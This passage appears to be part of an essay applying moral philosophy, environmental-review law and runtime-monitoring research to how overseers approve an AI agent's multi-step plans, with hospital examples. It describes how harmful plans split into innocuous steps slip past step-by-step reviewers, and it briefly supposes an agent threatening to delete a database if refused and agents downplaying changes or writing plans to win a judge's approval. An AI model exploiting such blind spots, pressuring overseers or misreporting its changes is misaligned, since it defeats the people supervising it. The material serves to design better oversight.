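Another response is that the self-torturer is mistaken about at least one step. As with the waiting-list plan, the changes at each step must add up to the overall change. So if he is worse off at 1,000 with all his money than he was at 0, at least one advance must have harmed him more than the $10,000 benefited him. This argument works only if each setting has a single value, whatever he compares it with, and someone who thinks his circular preferences are reasonable will deny that.

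Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that when such a series ends in pain, at least one step must make a difference. A victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. No single switch seems to make a difference the victim can notice, but all of them together cause agony. Suppose someone asks the victim "are you in pain?" after each switch is turned on. With no switches on, the answer is no. If each state felt just like the one before, the answer would still be no with all 1,000 on. But the answer is then yes, so at least one switch must change how the victim feels.

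The change may be very slight. Perhaps the victim would report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. Kagan adds that the victim might not notice it at all when comparing neighbouring states directly. State 66 and state 67 may seem identical side by side, although only state 66 feels the same as state 0. Anyone reviewing small changes therefore has good reason to keep comparing the current state with the starting point.

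Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a similar argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, and object that it gives the wrong advice about single choices. If some advance is a mistake, it is a mistake even when the offer won't be repeated. Suppose that Barry has chronic back pain and doctors offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't detect. It seems absurd to tell him to refuse. A defender of Kagan could accept that advice in some cases by arguing that a tiny increase in pain may add up over many years, but few people in Barry's position would be convinced.

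### Expected cost and its critics

Kagan also considers cases in which most acts have no effect and a few do a lot of harm. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens suffer, but a customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. It is still one chicken if the butcher orders 100 at a time, because the chance falls to 1 in 100.

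Suppose the 50 cuts to the advice line together cause 200 callers a week to give up, an average of four per cut. Each cut also saves enough money to help three patients a week elsewhere in the hospital. A reviewer who has no idea which cuts make callers give up should expect each one to do more harm than good, and should refuse even the first.

Budolfson argues that this sort of calculation often fails because people may know more than the average effect of a purchase. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes it as an argument about buffers in supply chains. Someone who learns how much slack a supply chain has may be confident that it is nowhere near a threshold, in which case the expected effect of one purchase is much smaller than the average effect. Kagan accepts the principle. A customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day can buy the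 67th without causing any more to suffer. Kagan and Budolfson disagree about how often people are in such a position.

The advice line may well have slack. Suppose a fifth of the nurses' time is idle at first. The first 22 cuts bring the line down to 80.2 hours and harm no callers, so a reviewer who refused them because of the average would be wasting money. The remaining 28 cuts harm about seven callers each. The average of four is therefore too high for the early cuts and too low for the later ones. Budolfson's objection is a good one against applying the average to every cut, but it also shows that the reviewer needs to find out how much slack the earlier cuts have left.

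Nefsky, who replied to Kagan in 2011, is sceptical for the further reason that appeals to expected value leave each person with either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms (2013)* defends Kagan's side by arguing that it makes little difference to expected value whether many acts each do slight harm or a few do a great deal. Either way, Nefsky's worry is more pressing for one shopper among millions than for a reviewer who decides on all 50 cuts, because the reviewer's decisions together determine whether 200 callers give up.

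### Three rules for the approver

The reviewer could compare each request with the previous week or with the starting point, or refuse any cut that goes below a minimum set beforehand. The table shows the result of each rule for the advice line, where the first 22 cuts are harmless and each of the next 28 loses about seven callers a week. Every cut helps three patients elsewhere. The last column gives the patients helped minus the callers lost.

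| Rule | Cuts approved, out of 50 | Hours left | Net result per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if the line is not noticeably worse than last week | 50 | 60.5 | −50 |
| Approve if the hospital is better off than before the first cut | 37 | 68.9 | +4 |
| Approve if at least 80 hours remain | 22 | 80.2 | +66 |

A reviewer who compares lost calls with the previous week's would never stop the cuts, because seven more are within the ordinary variation. The reviewer would approve even the sixty-ninth cut, which takes the line below half its original hours.

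Comparing with the starting point makes the damage much easier to see, since a hundred lost calls are harder to miss than seven. But the rule stops the cuts too late. After 22 cuts the hospital is ahead by 66, and the rule allows more cuts until nearly all of that gain is gone. The self-torturer would make the same mistake if he kept advancing as long as he preferred his current setting to 0.

The rule also fails if someone keeps moving the starting point. Suppose the agent makes only ten cuts a year, and each January the reviewer resets the starting point to the hours at the end of December. The line's hours never fall more than 9.6 percent below that year's starting point, but after five years and 50 cuts they are down to 60.5.

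The floor does best in the table partly because it is set at 80 hours, where the slack runs out, and the hospital might not know where that point is. But the floor does not have to be exact. A floor of 90 hours would have allowed ten cuts and a net gain of 30, and a floor of 70 would have allowed 35 cuts and a net gain of about 12, both better than the result of comparing with the start. This also weakens the complaint that any particular floor is arbitrary, because if one cut more or less hardly matters near the floor, the hospital loses little by refusing it.

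An agent whose task is to save money will probably cut the service down to the floor, so the hospital should set the floor at a level it would be content with. The agent could also keep the hours at 80 but replace experienced nurses with cheaper staff, so the hospital needs a second minimum for how many callers get useful advice. If half the callers move to another service, 80 hours may be wasteful, and the hospital should be able to lower the floor. It should do so in a separate decision that compares the new level with the original service, because a reviewer who can lower the floor whenever a request falls just below it will end up approving the same series of cuts.

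## The view that the whole plan must be judged first

A hospital that sets a floor for its advice line before the first cut follows Quinn's advice to fix a stopping point in advance. It also judges the whole series of cuts before any single one, and some moral philosophers think everything people do should be judged in this order. On their view, the moral test applies to complete courses of action, and whether a step is permissible depends on whether it is part of a permissible course.

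### Maximal options

Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends this view, which philosophers call maximalism. One option includes another if you can't take the first without taking the second, as baking a pumpkin pie includes baking a pie. A maximal option is a course of action so fully specified that no other available option includes it. (Portmore also counts an option as maximal if the only options that include it are equivalent to it in every way that matters morally.)

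Let F be whatever makes acts right, such as having the best consequences or conforming to Kant's categorical imperative. Maximalism then makes two claims:

- A maximal option is permissible if and only if it has F.
- Any other option is permissible if and only if some permissible option includes it.

Utilitarians and Kantians can both be maximalists, since the view leaves open what F is. But most moral theories apply F directly to every option, maximal or not, and Portmore thinks this creates problems for them.

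Brown (2017), in *Maximalism and the structure of acts*, describes a problem with using a single feature, F, to test whether acts are permissible. Plausibly, whatever a permissible act implies is also permissible. For example, if you may bake a pumpkin pie, you may bake a pie. But an act can have F while something it implies does not, so F can't be the test for both.

In Portmore's example, a patient needs an injection. The doctor's best option is to inject the proper dose. Not injecting is worse, since the patient would suffer for a few days before another doctor gave the drug. Injecting an improper dose is worst, because it would kill the patient. But the doctor despises the patient's race and is forming the intention to kill, so any injection she gave would be fatal. If we judge every option by its consequences, she ought to inject the proper dose and also ought not to inject, but she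 cannot do both. A maximalist applies the test only to fully specified options. Injecting the proper dose passes, so injecting is permissible too, although injecting an improper dose is not.

Permission does not pass in the other direction, from a loosely described act to every way of doing it. Portmore is permitted to feed his daughter, but not to feed her broken glass. Likewise, an agent's permission to write to patients does not cover every message it could send them.

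Some readers will object to maximalism that brushing your teeth is permissible because it prevents decay, not because of some longer course of action that includes it. Portmore answers that it would not be permissible if your only brush had wire bristles, or if every way of following it up were terrible. A better example involves two drugs that together cure a painful condition, though either one alone kills the patient. The doctor may give the first drug only because she may give both. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which two medicines were safe separately and fatal together. A reviewer who considered each injection alone would refuse both and leave the patient in pain.

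Maximalism is of limited help with the waiting list, because two steps can each be permissible without being permissible together. One acceptable plan closes the evening phone line on Tuesday and extends the deadline, and another sets the deadline on Monday and keeps the line open. Closing the line and setting the Monday deadline are each permissible, but a plan that does both may not be. An overseer who accepts maximalism therefore has to approve a particular plan and hold the agent to it. A reviewer who knows only that a good plan could include a step doesn't know whether the agent's plan is good.

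Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, defends nearly the opposite view, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, that an act is right if its outcome is no worse than the outcome of not doing it. Reviewers who answer yes or no to each step seem to make this comparison. The philosopher Jacob Ross objects with the case of Ace, whose small granddaughter has asked for water and who is about to give her arsenic by mistake. If Ace doesn't give her drain cleaner, he will give her the arsenic, which is worse, so the view implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner.

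Gustafsson replies that Ace also ought to give her water, and that this is the only way he can avoid doing wrong. That may be a good answer for Ace, who can consider all his options together. But a step reviewer who sees only the request to hand over drain cleaner, and who knows what will happen if it is refused, would approve it.

Gustafsson's positive argument starts from the logical point that an act ought to be done exactly when not doing it is wrong. A theory should therefore explain both facts in the same way. But "not doing it" is usually too unspecific to be a maximal option, so maximalists need a second, indirect explanation of why it is wrong. This makes maximalism less tidy, but that may be worth accepting, because the case of the two drugs suggests that some permissions are indirect.

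### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's best available plan may start with a step that will do harm unless the agent finishes the plan. Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades using a case best known in the version by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. Accepting and writing the review would be best, while accepting and never writing it would be worst, because then nobody would review the book. The professor is able to write the review, but after accepting would keep putting it off and never write it.

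Possibilists say Professor Procrastinate ought to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they hold that you are obliged to do something if and only if it is part of the best series of acts you can perform over the rest of your life. Actualists say Procrastinate ought to decline, because what would actually happen after declining is better than what would happen after accepting. The two sides can agree about what the professor is able to do, but they disagree about whether a predictable failure to do it affects what the professor should do now.

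The main objection to possibilism is that acting on the obligation it assigns can lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if Procrastinate will not write it. They also say that a friend asked for advice should tell Procrastinate to decline, even though this advice is false, because giving it is the best the friend can do. Fred Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell the child to turn right.

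Actualism has the opposite fault, since it seems to excuse people from obligations because of their own bad character. Worse, it can imply that someone ought to do something terrible. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a murderer will either kill one person today and nobody tomorrow, or nobody today and ten people tomorrow. The murderer could easily kill nobody on either day, yet according to actualism ought to kill one today. The actualists Jackson and Pargetter soften this by saying that people also have obligations about longer series of acts. On their view, Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and yet ought not to accept. This means that someone can be obliged to do two things together without being obliged to do each of them, which is a serious drawback.

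Portmore argues that the case leaves out a crucial fact, which is whether Procrastinate would write the review after firmly resolving now to do so. If so, Procrastinate should accept and make the resolution. If no resolution made now would have any effect, accepting and writing is not currently an option for Procrastinate, any more than having someone else write the review is. This view, called securitism, considers only the courses of action that a person can now ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an awkward consequence that Ross points out. If a person can't now ensure that they will behave well in five years, the verdict today may favour a lesser wrong, but it may change when the time comes and they can behave well again.

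### When the agent may not finish

An overseer is in the position of Procrastinate's friend, but has the advantage of being able to refuse. In the hospital example, the agent replaces the booking system by switching off the old one and starting the new one. A user may cancel the work halfway, a command may fail, or the agent may turn to something else. A possibilist overseer would approve the switch-off because the agent can complete the replacement, and an actualist would approve it only if the agent will. The overseer can't look up what will happen, so in practice has to estimate the chance that the agent will finish.

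Suppose (the values are invented) that a complete replacement is worth +10, leaving the old system alone is worth 0, and stopping halfway is worth −30. If the chance of finishing is *p*, the expected value of starting is:

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

Starting is better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 75 percent. If staff can restart the old system quickly, stopping halfway might be worth only −2, and *p* then needs to be above only about 17 percent. The table assumes that each step after the switch-off has an independent 1 percent chance of ending the work for good.

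| Steps after the switch-off | Chance of finishing | Expected value, no restart | Expected value, quick restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | +6.2 | +8.9 |
| 20 | 82% | +2.7 | +7.8 |
| 40 | 67% | −3.2 | +6.0 |

A possibilist overseer would approve all three plans in the table. An overseer who counts the chance of failure would refuse the longest plan, even though each of its steps is 99 percent reliable, unless staff could restart the old system. So an overseer who can make a plan reversible has much less need to settle the dispute between possibilists and actualists.

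Portmore's emphasis on control also helps identify an AI agent's options. In one of his cases, a demon will kill everyone if a golfer tees off and slices the ball, and will give a tiny reward if he tees off and doesn't. The golfer slices about half the time, however hard he tries not to. Portmore therefore denies that the golfer has the option of teeing off without slicing. He can only tee off while trying not to slice, which is far too risky. By the same reasoning, an overseer should evaluate the agent's attempt to replace the booking system, with whatever backup it has, rather than "replace the booking system without errors". The agent may be able to control more of the outcome by arranging for the new system to start automatically after the old one stops, so that a later cancellation can't leave the hospital with neither.

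Actualism becomes dangerous when the agent itself would cause the harm that follows a refusal. Suppose an agent would delete a whole database if the overseer refused to let it delete one patient's record. Approval has a better outcome than refusal, as it does in the murderer's case. But the overseer can also shut the agent down, an option missing from a form that offers only "yes" and "no". Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought" that takes people's failings into account and may require someone to do a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. An overseer could use this idea to contain an agent's failings, while still recording that the agent should not have created the choice.

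### Does a bad whole make its parts wrong?

Maximalism explains how a good plan can make its parts permissible. It doesn't follow that a bad plan makes its parts wrong, since the same parts may also belong to a good one. Criminal lawyers face this question when someone deliberately creates the conditions for their own defence. *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (Finkelstein and Katz, 2008) gives several examples, including a person who drinks in order to commit a crime while too drunk to be responsible, and another who sets a forest fire to justify burning someone else's property as a firebreak.

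Burning property may be right once a fire is spreading. In *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, Christopher (2011) considers three ways to treat such cases.

One approach is to allow the defence for the later act but punish the person for the earlier one. In the firebreak case, this means punishing the person for the arson even though making the firebreak was justified. *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2011) argues that this leaves no puzzle, because a person can be culpable at one time and innocent at a later time.

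Another response is to refuse the defence, so that the bad plan makes the otherwise permissible act wrong. Christopher (2017) writes in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that this is the law's predominant approach, but that most theorists prefer to allow the defence and punish the person for contriving the conditions for it. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, has scattered rules of this kind, such as one that denies self-defence to someone who used lethal force after provoking the attack in the same encounter.

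Theorists who rely on the earlier act have trouble with crimes that require a particular kind of conduct. Finkelstein and Katz imagine a burglar who has himself shot from a cannon through a jeweller's window. He was fully responsible while he arranged this but was not yet entering a building, and he was no longer in control when he did. An AI agent's log can have the same gap, with the bad purpose in one entry and the harm in another.

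The third approach makes this part of a general principle that the status of the whole plan determines that of its parts. Finkelstein and Katz favour it, partly because it also covers threats. It is normally wrong to kill someone to protect property, but threatening to do so might prevent both theft and violence. If the whole policy of making such threats and carrying them out is permissible, the principle implies that carrying one out is permissible too. Christopher objects that one act can belong to both a permissible plan and an impermissible one. Suppose A threatens to kill B for stealing, knowing that this will probably deter B but hoping that B will attack and give A an excuse to kill in self-defence. If B does attack, the killing is permissible as part of a plan to deter theft and impermissible as part of a plan to contrive a claim of self-defence.

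It seems best for an overseer to allow the later act and blame the earlier one. Suppose a hospital lets its AI agent skip a doctor's approval when the booking system is down. The agent switches the system off on a busy morning and then asks to use the emergency procedure. Refusing would make the patients in the waiting room suffer for what the agent did. The overseer should approve the procedure if nothing safer is available, stop the rest of the plan, and treat the switch-off as the wrong step. This works only if the overseer can tell who switched the system off, and it comes too late to prevent the disruption. An overseer who had read both steps in advance could have refused the first.

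### Where the whole ends

Judging the whole plan requires deciding what belongs to it. For possibilists, a maximal series of acts runs to the end of a person's life, and a reviewer with many requests to assess cannot use a boundary that wide. But a narrow boundary lets a user or an agent divide a plan that would fail review into several that would pass.

Environmental regulators have dealt with the problem of divided projects for decades. European Union law requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects. Ireland once exempted peat extraction on sites under 50 hectares. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not set such limits by size alone and ignore the combined effect of many projects. Otherwise developers could avoid assessment by splitting a project up. The court applied the same rule in 2008 to works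 on Madrid's ring road, which the city had divided into separate projects.

Lawyers in the United States use the term "segmentation" for splitting a project into parts and reviewing each one separately. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before approving them. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had approved a logging road without studying the timber sales it was for. The loggers needed the road and nobody would have built it without the sales, so a federal appeals court required the Forest Service to assess them together. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), another appeals court objected to separate reviews of four connected upgrades to one gas pipeline. In these cases, courts ask whether each project has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth doing even without the others. The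 decisions relied on regulations written by a White House office, which withdrew the regulations in 2025.

The Supreme Court limited how much an agency must review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing an environmental report of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the report inadequate because it did not fully examine the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency must consider the effects of the project under review, even if they occur far away or much later, but need not consider the effects of separate projects it might lead to. It also told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about where to stop. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower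 ground that the board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of harms from the oil.

These rules would catch some attempts to split an agent's plan. Removing patients who don't answer a letter has no point unless someone sends the letter, so those two steps belong together. But closing the evening phone line saves money whether or not anyone is cleaning up the waiting list, so it has independent utility. A hospital that borrowed the American test could review the closure separately and miss the harm. If the finance department's agent proposed the closure, a rule modelled on *Seven County* would also give the waiting-list reviewer a reason to ignore it.

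The Supreme Court's worry is still serious, since almost any plan affects others and a review that follows every connection will never end. A hospital could instead group steps by the people and services they affect. Any request that changes how patients contact the hospital would go to a reviewer who can see every current plan that relies on that contact. The reviewer would then see the deadline and the phone line together, even if two departments proposed them. This method would miss connections that nobody thought to list, but the reviewer wouldn't need to know in advance which steps interact.

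### Approval in layers

Even with a clear boundary, it may be impossible to judge a long plan in one sitting. The agent doesn't know who is on the waiting list until it has taken step 1, and may then have to revise every later step. A reviewer who approves a 200-step plan at the start has probably read most of the steps quickly, and some of them will change anyway.

Defenders of whole-plan review can reply that approval doesn't have to happen all at once. A British developer can get outline permission for a building and later submit details such as its layout and appearance. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered a leisure complex in London's Crystal Palace Park that had gone through this process. It held that if significant environmental effects become apparent only at the detailed stage, the authorities must require an assessment then, even though they have already granted outline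 permission.

The waiting-list plan could work the same way. The hospital would first approve an outline that states the purpose, the kinds of steps the agent may take, and the condition that every patient can reply until the deadline. After step 1, the agent would submit the letter, the dates and the ways to reply, and the reviewer would check them against the actual list. Closing the evening line later would require a new review because it would change one of the approved ways to reply. Routine steps that fit the approved details could go ahead without a new review.

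An outline such as "contact patients and update the list" would be too vague to evaluate, like Zimmerman's "John is pleased". The outline therefore has to include the conditions that make the plan acceptable, even when it leaves out the steps. It also has to specify where the agent can safely stop, because early approvals make later refusals more disruptive. A reviewer can reject the letter without disruption before it goes out, but not after thousands of patients have received it. If the agent can safely stop only before the first step or after the last, approving the plan in layers gives the reviewer little power to refuse the later layers.

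Someone must also decide which changes are large enough to need a new review. If the agent decides, it may describe an important change as minor, and an agent that has learned to please its judge may also write the original plan to win approval. Software can compare each action with the approved details, but minor revisions can add up, as the cuts to the advice line did, so the reviewer should compare each revision with the plan the hospital first approved. Reviewers can do this only if the plan is written down, though experiments are needed to show how much they gain from seeing it in advance.

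## The view that each step can be judged in its full circumstances

Reviewing whole plans would matter less if every bad plan contained at least one bad step and a well-informed reviewer could spot it. *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009), a post on the philosophy blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, briefly argues that every bad plan does contain a bad step.

### Drinking and driving

The post replies to Douglas Portmore, who had argued that a moral theory must evaluate sequences of acts as well as single acts, because agglomeration fails. For example, driving home is usually permissible and so is drinking alcohol, but drinking and then driving is not. According to the post, this holds for loosely described acts such as "driving home", but every actual drive happens in particular circumstances, and driving while drunk is wrong by itself. The post suggests that any sequence that seems wrong will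 likewise include at least one act that is wrong when described in its circumstances.

It also claims that people who seem to judge sequences are really judging single acts in context. Someone who says you shouldn't drink and drive means you shouldn't drive when drunk. If they insisted that the sequence was also wrong in its own right, it would be hard to know what they were adding.

Portmore had also appealed to duties that leave people some choice about when to act. Suppose you must give to charity either at the office or at home. It may seem that neither omission is wrong on its own, only the two together. The post answers that once you have given nothing at the office, giving nothing at home is wrong, although it would have been fine if you had given at the office.

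This view works well for the waiting list case. Closing a quiet phone line is usually permissible, but it is wrong during the reply period. If the agent had closed the line first, setting the deadline would have been the wrong step. Either way, the hospital can object to one step without a theory of how to judge sequences.

### Does this rescue step approval?

The post is about what makes acts wrong and doesn't address what reviewers can see. A reviewer could agree with all of it and still approve the closure, because the request mentions only a little-used phone line. To recognise that this step is wrong, the reviewer needs a description such as "Close the evening line while patients have until day 14 to answer a letter that some can answer only by phoning in the evening." That description includes the plan's first three steps and some of their results, so the verdict is about one step but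 depends on the others, as in Dancy's account of context.

The argument therefore supports reviewing each request in light of the steps that came before it, but not approving requests without that context. Whether such review still counts as judging a plan step by step is partly a matter of definition. The central philosophical disagreement is over whether a plan can be unacceptable when every step in it, fully described, is acceptable.

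The claim that every bad plan contains a step that is wrong in its full circumstances becomes empty if a step's description may include anything at all. The last step of any bad plan could then be described as "completing a bad plan", which makes it wrong by definition. Brown's smallest parts had the same weakness, since nobody could value them without first valuing the whole. To make the claim useful, its defenders have to identify the wrong step from facts such as who can still reply and what the hospital has promised, without assuming a verdict on the plan.

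People who say a plan can be wrong even though none of its steps is wrong have to give an example and show that no further detail would reveal a wrong step. Kwame's unequal payments to his twins are a good candidate, if he makes both at once. The plan with 200 independent risks is another, since a fuller description of its last step adds only that 199 others came before it. The argument from full descriptions seems right about steps that interact and about most broken promises, but much weaker where small risks or harms accumulate.

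It is also unclear how much of the future counts as part of an act's circumstances. In the post's examples, earlier acts are the context for later ones. But someone who starts drinking at a remote pub, with a car outside and no other way home, may already be doing wrong. An actualist can judge the drinking wrong because actualists take into account what the person will go on to do. A reviewer can check earlier acts in a log, but has no record of what will happen next.

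### Safety and liveness

A distinction from computer science helps show when a bad plan must contain an identifiable point of failure. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. They define a property as a set of such sequences.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. The term is technical, and the bad thing need not be dangerous. It must happen at an identifiable point, though, and nothing that follows can undo it. If σ is a run, σᵢ is its first *i* states and P is the property, then P is a safety property when:

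if σ is not in P, then for some *i*, no continuation of σᵢ is in P

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still satisfy it:

every finite run has some continuation that is in P

"No patient loses a place without having had a way to reply" is a safety property, meaning that it forbids something from ever happening. "Every patient who needs an appointment eventually gets one" is a liveness property. It requires something to happen eventually, and however long a patient has waited, the appointment could still come tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So any requirement that can be checked one run at a time combines a safety part and a liveness part, although either may be trivial.

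When a plan breaks a safety property, some step is the first to make the failure irreversible. That step, described with its history, is a natural candidate for the wrong one. The charity example has such a step because home is your last chance to give. A liveness property has no point at which failure becomes certain. Scrooge, who doesn't know which chance will be his last, can always tell himself that he may give tomorrow. The cuts to the advice line also have no definite point of failure until the hospital sets a floor, which turns "keep a decent service" into a safety property.

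The point of no return can also come after the step a reviewer should refuse. The agent could reopen the evening line on Wednesday, so patients lose their chance to reply only when the deadline passes on day 14. But the reviewer gets no request then, because the agent set up the removals on Monday. The reviewer has to refuse the closure on Tuesday, under a stricter rule such as "do not close any way to reply while a deadline is running".

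### What refusals can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next one would break a policy. Because such a monitor can't see the future, it must reject any partial run that would be unacceptable if the program stopped there, even if later steps would have made up for it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

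If a reviewer can only approve or refuse an agent's steps, and sees them one at a time with no other information, each decision depends only on the step itself. The reviewer in effect has a list of allowed steps and will pass any plan made of them, in any order. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A reviewer who allows both reading and sending will allow them in the forbidden order. Without knowing the earlier steps, the reviewer can prevent this only by banning reading or sending altogether.

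A reviewer who sees the history only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. More generally, this reviewer can refuse any step that would break a rule at that point, if the record and the rule are good enough, which can be hard to achieve. Schneider points out that a rule about sending has to cover every way a message can leave the system, including obscure ones. A rule about ways to reply would also have to cover taking down the web form and changing the phone number printed in the letter.

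Neither reviewer can make an agent finish. An agent that does nothing doesn't break any ban, and a reviewer can't make it act by refusing further steps. In another of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still stop and provide nothing.

| Requirement | Reviewer who sees one step | Reviewer who also sees the history |
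|---|---|---|
| Never delete a patient's record | Can enforce it | Can enforce it |
| Close no way to reply while a deadline is running | Can enforce it only by banning all such closures | Can enforce it |
| Every patient eventually gets an appointment | Cannot enforce it | Cannot enforce it |

The history-aware reviewer can't enforce time limits, such as a policy that forbids keeping anyone from a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This policy is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the breach because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider notes that the monitor could instead enforce a limit on the number of program steps by halting the program. A hospital can't use that solution because its patients' waits are measured in days, not program steps.

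Checking some policies also requires comparing different possible runs, so the log of a single run isn't enough. Whether a program leaks secret information depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different. Similarly, whether an agent treats patients differently because of where they live depends on what it would have done if they had lived elsewhere.

Bans combine more easily than permissions do, because adding one ban never breaks another. If one monitor enforces a rule about patients' contact with the hospital and another enforces a rule about their data, using both monitors enforces both rules. But adding a ban may prevent useful work, and a reviewer could enforce every ban perfectly by refusing everything.

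### The clinic that closed too soon

Suppose an AI agent is moving a clinic that gives 300 appointments a week. On Friday it closes the old building, whose lease ends that night. Over the weekend it has the equipment moved, and on Sunday it asks to open the new building the next morning. A reviewer with the full history has approved every step so far, and none has broken a rule. Then the fire inspector reports that the new building has failed its inspection. Repairs and a second inspection will take four weeks.

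If the reviewer approves the opening, staff will treat patients in an unsafe building. If the reviewer refuses, patients will have neither clinic for four weeks. Refusing is probably right, but the plan still ends badly. A refusal on Friday would have kept the old clinic open, assuming the hospital could extend the lease.

Using full descriptions, a reviewer can identify Friday's step as the wrong one, since the agent closed a clinic before its replacement had passed inspection. The reviewer could even have seen that the inspection report was missing. But the missing report counted against the closure only because of what might happen next. If one new building in five fails inspection, each failure takes four weeks to fix, and the clinic handles 300 appointments a week, closing on Friday loses an average of 0.2 × 4 × 300 = 240 appointments. Avoiding that loss may be worth paying another month's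 rent. To compare the two, the reviewer needs a forecast as well as the history.

The hospital can do some of this forecasting in advance by writing a rule that the old clinic may not close until the new one has opened. A history-aware reviewer can enforce this rule without predicting anything, and patients will have a clinic even if the plan stops halfway. But the rule is stricter than necessary. It forbids closing for a weekend to move, even after the new building has passed inspection, and a hospital with one set of equipment may be unable to run both clinics at once. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the intended one, but may rule out acceptable runs.

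Another possibility is to hold a step back until the rest is ready. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's analysis to AI agents whose actions may be irreversible, and considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A mechanism can enforce this rule if it can hold the payment until the agent confirms, then release both. A reviewer who has to decide before the payment goes out can't enforce it, because refusing a later step won't produce the confirmation, and refusing the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. Delaying the clinic's closure until the new building is ready would help in the same way, but only partly, because the new clinic needs the old one's equipment.

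### Rules that depend on the path

Researchers have recently begun to write rules for AI agents that take earlier steps into account. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give such rules a general form:

π(agent, steps so far, proposed step, shared record) = probability of a violation

Ordinary access control, which lists the actions each agent may take, is the special case that ignores earlier steps, so it can't distinguish a harmless email from one sent just after the agent has read a confidential database. Because the shared record includes other agents' actions, a suitable rule could catch the phone-line closure even if the finance department's agent proposed it. Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework but no experimental test of it. They leave open how to detect gradual drift when every step scores below the limit, and whether a rule could reliably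 score a simulated continuation of the path. Such a rule would provide the forecast that the clinic's reviewer lacked.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about which actions may come before or after others. For example, a rule can require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before it looks up their order. On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77 to 100 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84 to 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

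"After" rules are harder to enforce, as Schneider's result predicts. If an agent has to close every file it opens, Agent-C can't reject the opening, because the agent may still close the file later. If the agent tries to end the session with a file still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

The system in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around this by treating "done" as one more step to approve. It does not let the agent finish while any duty remains open, which turns "eventually book the trip" into a ban on stopping early. The agent can still waste its time, and MENTOR stops after a preset number of calls, so it also gives advice, such as which missing step to take first. Anand and colleagues report that agents under other guards often repeated refused calls. On a set of banking tasks, the small open model Llama 3.1 completed no task correctly in all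 five attempts without MENTOR, but did so on 76 percent of tasks with MENTOR's written advice.

MENTOR also looks ahead in a limited way. It models the task as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment determines their results, and it blocks any step that makes a later breach unavoidable. This check might not stop Friday's closure, because the new building might still pass its inspection. The reviewer needed to know how likely the building was to fail, as well as whether it could still pass.

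*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) provides evidence that directing an agent can achieve more than checking its actions. It compares three versions of a customer-service agent running on GPT-5.4. The first had no guard. The second had a guard that read the whole conversation but stepped in only when the agent proposed a change to an account. If the guard refused the change, it explained what was missing. In the third, a separate model tracked the agent's progress through a map of the required procedure and told the agent what to do next. The table gives the percentage of telecom tasks that each version completed correctly in all four attempts.

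| Version | Tasks where the agent had to avoid a forbidden change | Tasks where it had to complete a permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 4 |
| Guard on account changes | 49 | 3 |
| Guidance through the procedure | 72 | 55 |

The guard on account changes helped slightly with avoiding forbidden changes but did not help with completing permitted ones. Telecom is a favourable test for guidance because about half of its policy requirements specify an order of steps, and many of those steps don't trigger the guard because they don't change the account. In retail, where fewer than 4 percent of the requirements specify an order, all three versions scored about 60 percent overall.

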